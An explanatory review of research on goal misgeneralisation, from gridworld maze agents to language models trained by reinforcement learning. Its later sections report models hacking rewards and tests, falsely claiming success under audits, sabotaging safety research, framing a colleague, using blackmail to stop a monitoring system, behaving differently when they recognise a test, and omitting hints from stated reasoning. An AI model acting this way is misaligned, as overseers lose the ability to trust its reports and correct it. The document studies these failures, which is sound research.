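An adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret would be less useful, because it could choose unsolvable levels. When the researchers tried this in a maze, in most conditions about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. Seeking high regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is zero, so no policy has any regret there.

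### Three gridworlds and three ways of training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in simplified versions of Langosco and colleagues' games. A mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and each episode lasts at most 128 steps.

| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random square | Reach the corner |
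| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

These classifications are approximate because, for instance, walls may cut off the cheese, or the keys may all lie on the best route between the chests.

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode. The researchers also made the dish more prominent than the cheese. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, six of which mark the dish's position and only one the cheese's.

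They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, draws new levels from the same fixed mix throughout training.
- Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the fixed mix, estimates the agent's regret in them and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
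- ACCEL does the same, but also makes edited copies of the levels that the agent has just trained on and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments the edits change walls and starting positions, and in Keys and Chests they can also move a key or chest. They never move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys or chests, so they can multiply distinguishing levels but can't create the first one.

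PLR and ACCEL both estimate regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other, an oracle, calculates the true maximum. In the cheese environments it finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting items. The oracle needs complete knowledge of the game, so it shows what a better estimator might achieve in future.

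### How rare is too rare?

With ordinary training, the mice learned the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests only when about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. By comparison, placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun episodes prevented most failures.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the low returns came from wrong goals rather than lost skills. All the agents in the cheese environments did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the agents that missed the cheese tended to reach the proxy target instead. Keys and Chests has no equally clear proxy target, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. An average above three suggests that it was collecting too many, because those levels have only three chests. This is a more direct check than the one Langosco and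 colleagues made in CoinRun.

The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent misgeneralisation depends heavily on the details of the task, and also on training time. When only one grid marked the dish in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even if that share was small, so the failures there were largely due to the researchers' decision to make the dish prominent. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinarily trained agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the standard 200 million steps. With still smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps were not enough for ordinary training to match most of the regret-based methods.

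Ordinary training needed a share of distinguishing levels about ten times as large in Cheese in the Corner as in Cheese on a Dish. Episode length might explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun, but it doesn't explain this difference. A mouse that waits in an empty corner uses all 128 steps, so distinguishing levels take up more than their share of training in Cheese in the Corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches the dish. If episode length were the explanation, the corner mazes should have needed the smaller share.

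Perhaps it matters more whether the agent has to look for an object. The dish moves from level to level, so a mouse that pursues it must already locate objects, while a mouse that goes to the corner can ignore the cheese. But a CoinRun agent can also ignore the coin in training, and 2% had a large effect there, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What the search for high-regret levels adds

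The regret-based methods often succeeded where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle remained robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Training in the cheese environments takes about 6,100 rounds, with 256 copies of the environment running in parallel. By a rough calculation, ACCEL would find only about 16 distinguishing levels in the whole run if it samples 256 new levels per round on average. Ordinary training with 1% distinguishing levels would encounter about 15,600, and it still produced mice that misgeneralised in the corner mazes. The number of different distinguishing levels therefore seems to matter less than how much of the training takes place in them.

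The regret-based methods used the same number of training steps as ordinary training, but their runs took about twice as long (80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese environments) because they also had to try out levels to estimate regret. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training still did worse than most of them at the lowest shares, even when it ran for 7.5 times as long.

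An average return doesn't show where an agent fails, so the researchers kept the maze layout and starting square fixed and placed the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn. They coloured each square by the agent's average return with the cheese there. An agent that just heads for the corner would score well only when the cheese was on its route.

In these maps, agents succeeded on more squares as α increased or the training method became more advanced. Some agents still had blind spots, squares where they did badly although they could handle cheese elsewhere. Each map shows one agent in one layout, so a particular blind spot may not recur in another training run. But the maps show that a high average can hide positions where an agent fails, and minimax regret is meant to eliminate such failures.

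### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ordinary training did better than ACCEL, the most flexible method in the comparison, when ACCEL had to estimate regret from the agent's own best results. ACCEL did well in this environment when it used the oracle instead.

The estimate can fail. Suppose an agent in a level with ten keys and three chests collects keys for so long that it never opens more than one chest. Its best return so far and its current return are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about zero. Its true regret is close to 2, because it could have opened all three chests. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the same agent might sometimes open three by chance and at other times only two, which gives a higher estimate. The program would keep the ordinary level and discard the one that could correct the agent.

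Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly explain that chests are much rarer in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by accident. They suggest that biased estimates misdirected ACCEL even more than they did PLR because of ACCEL's flexibility.

The problem could be serious outside gridworlds. An estimate based on past returns reveals a wrong goal only if the agent has sometimes achieved the intended one in the same level. The more consistently an agent pursues the proxy, the less likely it is to have done so. Training a separate agent to look for higher returns, or using a critic's predictions, might give better estimates, but the oracle results don't show how well either would work.

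### Who supplies the levels and the reward?

The search can find only levels that the generator or the edits can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels, once identified, can be included in training. They acknowledge that other approaches may be needed if no such levels are available before deployment.

The researchers also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could place the cheese in a random square, and it could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when α was 0. But a designer who knows that the cheese should move could put it in random squares in 10% of the training levels and use the ordinary method. The search would be most valuable in a simulator that varies many features at once, where nobody knows which of them separates the goals. The experiments in the three gridworlds don't test this, because the researchers chose each pair of goals in advance.

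In another, more realistic experiment, the misplaced cheese in the rare training levels was always within a limited region around the corner, but at test it could be anywhere. Ordinary training led to low returns whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods trained on more of the misplaced-cheese levels and in some cases learned the intended goal. Rare, short displacements can therefore be enough to teach that goal, a question the CoinRun studies left open, but apparently only if training repeats them often.

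The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked. Searching for high regret could magnify a mistake in one of them. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for standing beside a certain wall in one level out of 10,000. Ordinary training would hardly be affected, but a program that searches for high regret would keep selecting that level, because a mouse that goes to the cheese misses the mistaken reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain there while still encouraging safe behaviour.

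### Keeping two possible goals

Armstrong and colleagues had already tried something similar in CoinRun. In their method, a human chooses between a reward for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. They also tested a "prudent" agent that received no human answer and maximised the average of the two rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the blind program |
|---|---|---|
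| Blind program that moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent with the human's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The prudent agent gained more than half of the benefit without being told which goal was right. Averaging is sensible when an agent can achieve both goals, as it often can in CoinRun. It would work less well if pursuing one goal prevented the other, as in Cheese on a Dish, where touching the dish ends the episode.

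The approach needs access to some levels that distinguish the goals, though it doesn't need a correct reward in them. Because it explores these levels before generating its two candidate rewards, the later test was not a zero-shot test of the whole method. The approach also helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates, which is easier to achieve in a game with one prominent object than in a task where the intended goal involves many features. Armstrong and colleagues tested only CoinRun, and they describe success in one environment as a good start.

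### A language model as judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, assumed that designers can run an agent in new levels but have no reward for them. They used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to judge the agent's behaviour instead.

The researchers trained agents in the Procgen maze with the cheese placed in a region at the top right, varying the region's size as Langosco and colleagues had done. After 50 million steps, they paused training and gave a language model a written description of the task and examples of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, its answer identified the problem that the cheese was always in the top-right region.

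The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese and recorded 158 routes. They formed 1,800 pairs from these and asked the language model which route in each pair was better. Its answers slightly favoured whichever route came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They used these preferences to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a route is. They then trained the agent for another 25 million steps in its original mazes, using the reward model's predictions as the reward.

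The method increased the agent's reward in mazes with randomly placed cheese for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. In the other settings it did about as well as ordinary training. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, it made no difference. The reward model might have penalised an agent for ignoring cheese elsewhere, but no maze in the final stage of training had cheese elsewhere. A better reward model would not solve that problem, because the agent also has to train in mazes where the reward model's judgement matters.

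The language model could judge routes through mazes it couldn't solve. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but solved only 10% of mazes itself. This is encouraging for the idea of supervising agents that have skills the judge lacks, although an error rate of almost a quarter is high for such a simple question. The researchers also describe training only one agent with each kind of reward, so differences between random seeds may account for some of the gains.

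### Asking a mentor

All the remedies above change what the agent learns. Trinh and colleagues instead left their CoinRun agent unchanged and had it ask a mentor for help. This approach suits cases where levels that separate the goals first appear at deployment.

The agent got more coins when it asked for help based on its uncertainty about its next action than when it had no help, even if it rarely asked. This held for all five measures of uncertainty tested, and none was clearly better than the others. But most of the requests came too late.

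Trinh and colleagues therefore also tested an anomaly detector, a network that learns what training observations look like and flags observations that differ. It worked better when given the agent's internal activity than when given the game picture, where the coin is only a small detail. But even the better version did only about as well as asking the mentor for help at random moments, and its requests had no apparent connection with misplaced coins. The experiment shows that a competent mentor is useful, but not that the agent can recognise when its goal is wrong.

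Better timing could still help a great deal. When the researchers trained a network on the test levels to decide who should act, the combined system got the coin more often than the mentor did alone. Such training isn't realistic, because designers are assumed not to have the test levels.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended this work to 19 environments, including Procgen games, gridworlds and simulated robot tasks. The agent had to decide when to hand control to the expert and when to take it back, and it could not practise with the expert beforehand. None of the 23 methods they compared was consistently the best, and all fell substantially short of the best achievable performance. The benchmark covers unfamiliar tasks in general, so a method that does well on it may not be detecting wrong goals.

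They also proposed choosing between methods before deployment by testing them in the training environment, with a weakened copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This worked well in several environments. It may be less suitable for goal misgeneralisation, because the weakened copy fails through lack of skill, whereas a misgeneralising agent is still skilled and may not seem uncertain.

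Other researchers have developed a mathematical theory of asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) consider an agent that can make irreparable mistakes and can consult a mentor only a limited number of times. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) show that, under standard assumptions, an agent can learn safely and effectively by combining a mentor's help with knowledge transferred between similar situations.

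The 2025 theory assumes that an action the mentor has called safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. This assumption may not hold in cases of goal misgeneralisation. Two CoinRun levels may differ only in the few pixels that show a coin, yet the right action may be to run on in one and to stop for the coin in the other. If the agent's measure of similarity ignores those pixels, the agent will wrongly apply the mentor's advice from the first level to the second, without asking again.

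## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The agents described so far began as networks with random weights and learned all their skills in their training environments. A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, because its developers first train it to predict text from a vast collection of documents, and usually then to follow instructions. They can describe the intended goal in words, and the model acts by writing text, which may include commands to run a program or search the web.

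The same experimental design still works for language models, but a wrong goal may come from training before the reinforcement learning, and researchers can be less sure that a test situation is new to the model.

### Two early cases

Shah and colleagues included a language model among their examples, though that example involved no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher had to do the same for new expressions, without any change to its weights.

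The model coped well with one or three unknowns, but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, then correctly answered 8 once the user had replied. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt had told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, but this instruction did not prevent the failure when every example also fitted another goal.

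Shah and colleagues' other example, InstructGPT, may not be a case of goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had tuned the model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had seen few harmful requests in training, so the goal "give an informative answer" had worked as well there as the intended one. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first. If they preferred informative answers to harmful requests, the reward was misspecified. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

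### The right answer is always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a language-model equivalent of the CoinRun experiment. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the biased training set of 1,266 questions, the correct answer was always option A. A control set contained the same questions with the options shuffled. In both sets, the model was rewarded for correct answers, with a small extra reward for using the right format, but in the biased set, always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems.

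The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. The test had 135 new questions with shuffled options.

After control training, Qwen2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) chose A 33% of the time and got 67% of the questions right. After biased training, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what always choosing A would score. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although their training had given them the same opportunity to rely on the answer's position.

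The models also wrote out their working, which allows a check on skill that isn't possible with maze agents. In one example, Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, but chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2. Mishra and colleagues counted the answers in which the working was right but the chosen option was wrong. One method used a program to compare the last number in the working with the correct answer, and the other used a second language model to judge the working.

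| Model | Control training | Biased training | Biased, then 200 steps on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% / 14.1% | 2.7% / 11.1% | 3.0% / 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

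*Share of test answers with correct working and a wrong option, according to the program / the judge.*

A model that always chooses A is right in about a quarter of shuffled questions, so at most about 75% of its answers can combine correct working with a wrong choice. If Qwen2.5 3B always chose A, the judge's results imply that its working was correct in almost nine tenths of the questions it got wrong, while the program's results imply only about a quarter. The diagnosis depends on which figure is closer to the truth. Both measures rise sharply for the middle-sized models, which is good evidence that those models kept at least part of their skill. Neither measure rises for Llama 3.2 1B, so weak arithmetic may explain many of its errors.

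It is less clear whether "choose A" counts as a goal. It resembles always pressing "right" in the corridor, and choosing a letter is hardly the non-trivial task that Shah and colleagues require. The result shows that a model trained with a correct reward can learn to ignore its own working, but either a goal or a simple habit would explain this.

The order of training may have encouraged that habit. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give the letter before the working, and only in the last stage to do the working first. In the first two stages, the answer couldn't depend on any written working. By the last stage, a model that always chose A was already right every time. GRPO rewards answers only for being better than others in the same group, so it would have done little to make such a model start using its working. Similarly, in the mazes, a goal learned early could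 hinder the learning of a later one. The control models went through the same stages without trouble, so the order can't be the whole cause. An experiment with working first throughout would show how much the order contributed.

### How far the habit spreads

Mishra and colleagues also tested the models on 50 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A for 77% of them on average after biased training, compared with 27% after control training. They then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the biased model chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, compared with 4% for the control. When they swapped the options, the biased model never chose killing, which shows that it was choosing by position rather than from a preference for violence.

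Another 200 training steps with shuffled options almost completely corrected Qwen2.5 3B on the maths test. Shah and colleagues count a skill as already present if a little tuning brings it out, and by that standard the model already had the skill to choose correctly. Qwen2.5 1.5B recovered less well: two of its three runs still chose A in about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still chose killing in 70% of attempts when that was option A. Correcting a habit in the setting where the model learned it therefore doesn't guarantee that the habit disappears elsewhere.

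### A cue for searching the web

In the maths experiment, the proxy was perfectly correlated with the reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied weaker correlations in a model that could use tools. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, whatever tools it used. In one condition, every factual question began with a made-up web index label. Other conditions used a tag reading "REFERENCE" or an instruction to mark the final answer with tags.

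The researchers tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue label. The label raised its search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on DeepMath, the harder set used in training. In models trained without any cue, adding the same cues at test changed the rate by less than two percentage points. The model had apparently learned to search when it saw the label, as well as when it needed a fact.

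Searching is a means to an answer, so this case is closer to the useless keys than to the coin. The reward did not penalise searching, and most of the extra searches did little harm. Accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, although the search rate rose only to 9.5%. Even if every one of those searches had spoiled an answer, they would not explain the whole 11.8-point drop, so the instruction must have affected something else too.

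Yang and colleagues varied how often the tag instruction accompanied factual questions rather than maths problems:

| Cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
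| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The model still relied on the cue with 20% exceptions, although smaller shares had prevented most failures in CoinRun and the simplified mazes. One likely reason is that a model learns little from an exception if acting on the proxy doesn't reduce its reward, and a needless search usually leaves the answer correct. Training also lasted only 30 steps. Yang and colleagues trained one model per condition, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% could easily move with another seed.

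Cues associated with programming, such as the header of a code notebook, had no comparable effect when they accompanied the maths problems. Yang and colleagues say this is because the model never got much better at those problems. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed at 45–50%. This recalls Langosco and colleagues' condition that an agent must first learn a robust skill. But the programming cues also had little effect when attached to factual questions, adding at most 3.5 points to the search rate, so the meaning of a cue seems to matter as well. A maze agent starts with no information about what coins are for, but a language model has already been trained on text about web indexes and may associate them with searching before reinforcement learning begins.

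To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then changed the search rate on maths problems by at most 0.3 points, with no loss of accuracy. The remedy depends on knowing which decision to supervise. The judge might also call a search unnecessary when a good model would know the fact. The search rate on factual questions can therefore help check whether the model has learned when to search or just to search less.

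### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Prior training can also matter because reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen one of several behaviours that a model already has, instead of building a new one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately extreme case by training Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters, each about half of the time. Alice answers science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses the same questions when they are labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse.

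They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on those with label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions are the same under both labels, so the model hadn't forgotten the science.

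The researchers planted this failure, so it is no guide to how often such failures occur. Their mathematical analysis is more informative, because it covers the case that matters for goal misgeneralisation, where two behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ), and training changes only the scores η. If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and R is the model's overall average, training changes ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). For two policies that both earn the highest reward r*, it follows that

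rate of change of ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − R)

As long as R is below r*, whichever policy started out more likely increases its lead over the other. Suppose a model pursues the intended goal 10% of the time, pursues a proxy 20% of the time and does something useless the remaining 70%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the useless behaviour earns 0. By the time training has reduced the useless behaviour to 1%, the model pursues the proxy 92.5% of the time and the intended goal only 6.5%. Training amplified the proxy's initial lead even though the reward never favoured it.

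Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But if the mechanism operates in practice, a language model's goal after reinforcement learning depends partly on what it tended to do beforehand, which the designers may not know.

### When the reward pays for the loophole

Much of the research on language models concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, for instance by passing a programming test without solving the problem. Because the scoring is flawed, the hacking itself is a case of reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation. Only the model's behaviour in new settings, where that reward is unavailable, is evidence of how its goals generalise.

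MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported that models trained at the AI company Anthropic, after learning to hack coding tasks, also reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research in other settings. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct solution would fail, and included hints in the prompt about ways to pass anyway. As a control, they trained other models on a version without the loopholes.

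They then measured misbehaviour in settings unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model acted as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for a legal violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. They combined these results with those from 101 conversation scenarios run by an automated auditor into a single score, where higher is worse. The five runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than the controls.

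Jose and Stastny suggest that learning to reward hack makes the model behave badly in other ways because text from its original training links reward hacking with bad behaviour in general. A goal of passing the tests by any means doesn't explain this result well, because framing a colleague doesn't help the model pass them.

The effect of a remedy called inoculation prompting supports this. During training, researchers added a statement that hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to hack, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. The reward and the hack were the same, and only the description of the hack had changed. Nothing like this is possible with a maze agent, because going to the corner has no moral meaning for it.

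Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than the models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55. Part of the difference came from the documents alone, which had already made it behave worse in the blackmail scenario. Another set of documents, which linked hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, did spread as intended. They conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they tested only one model and one environment.

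Other evidence on inoculation is mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found low rates of misbehaviour in every test except the one about framing a colleague. On average, the rate was highest with a prompt that invited the model to hack. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation.

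A remedy can also appear to work because the test lacks the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in models trained to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. They mixed programs containing hidden security flaws with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed programs, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers as code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even with only 20% flawed programs. Inoculation left a similar weakness, since prompts that resembled the inoculating statement could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

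Reward hacking can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) took three models trained by reinforcement learning and tested them on programming problems from LeetCode. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 10% to 14% involved cheating.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a broader set of experiments, which a team from IBM and the University of Notre Dame presented at the ICML conference in 2026. The models played four "vulnerability games":

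- They met harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and learned to respond safely or unsafely according to the style.
- They graded their own answers under occasional audits, and learned to claim success whatever the truth.
- They wrote summaries for a reward based on word overlap, and produced text that scored well but was less useful.
- They submitted code to an automated scorer, and learned to change the score.

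The team found that models that had learned one exploit often used or discovered others more readily, and that a "student" model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. IBM Research presents this as misalignment that can arise even when the reward is correct. That description best fits the writing-style game. In the other three games, cheating earned reward directly, so they test misspecified rewards, and only the transfer between games is evidence about generalisation. IBM Research gives no rates, so its account doesn't show how strong the transfer was or how it compared with transfer in models trained without loopholes. The proposed remedies are balanced training data, fewer hidden correlations and more varied tests, much the same as for maze agents.

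### Drift during a task

A language-model agent may also abandon its goal partway through a long task, which is called goal drift. For example, an agent told to buy only from the cheapest supplier might do so for a hundred orders, then begin to favour a supplier whose messages fill its recent context. The network's weights don't change during the task, but the text in its context does. Goal misgeneralisation differs in that the agent learns the wrong goal in training and can act on it from the first step in a new situation.

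When a model goes wrong during a long task, the cause may be an unfamiliar situation or the text that has accumulated. These can be hard to tell apart from the model's behaviour, because long tasks often lead into unfamiliar situations. An experimenter could present the situation in which the model went wrong to a fresh copy, with the original instructions and no history. If the copy also goes wrong, the history isn't needed to explain the failure. If it behaves well, the accumulated text is a more likely cause. The two explanations can still overlap, because training may have made the model too ready to follow recent text.

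### What makes a language model hard to test

A maze agent can't recognise that it is in an experiment, but Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading language models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. They also cite reports of models reasoning about how a test will score them. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Their own model is an extreme case, because it would look harmless to anyone who tried it only with label A. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. A scenario in which an AI can expand its influence by framing another colleague reads like fiction, and a model might act out the role the story suggests. Researchers can probe this by keeping the decision the same while varying how realistic the scenario is, but they can't assume that a change in behaviour reflects a change of goal.

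A model's reasoning is not a reliable guide to the goal it has learned. In the multiple-choice experiment, correct working did not determine which option the model chose. Explanations can also leave things out. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Young in which models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer. A model's stated views are no more reliable, since Jose and Stastny's model approved of reward hacking and still misbehaved after learning it.

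Experimenters who train an agent in a maze know every level it has trained on, but few people outside the company that developed a language model know what it has read or which rewards it has already received. A situation or behaviour that seems new may therefore not be new to the model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reduces this problem by using models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a standard part of development. Any hacking is then more likely to come from the experiment itself, but the results may not hold for current models, which have had much more of that training. Brown and Young, who had chosen every stage of their agents' training, could predict much of the agents' behaviour from that history.

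An agent may also do poorly in a new environment for reasons unrelated to its goal. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning improved substantially on other tasks in the same environment, but that the gains carried over less reliably to environments with different background knowledge, observations or actions. An agent that fails at an unfamiliar website may not know how to use it. The strongest of these experiments therefore change only a small detail between training and test, such as the order of four options or a label in front of a question.
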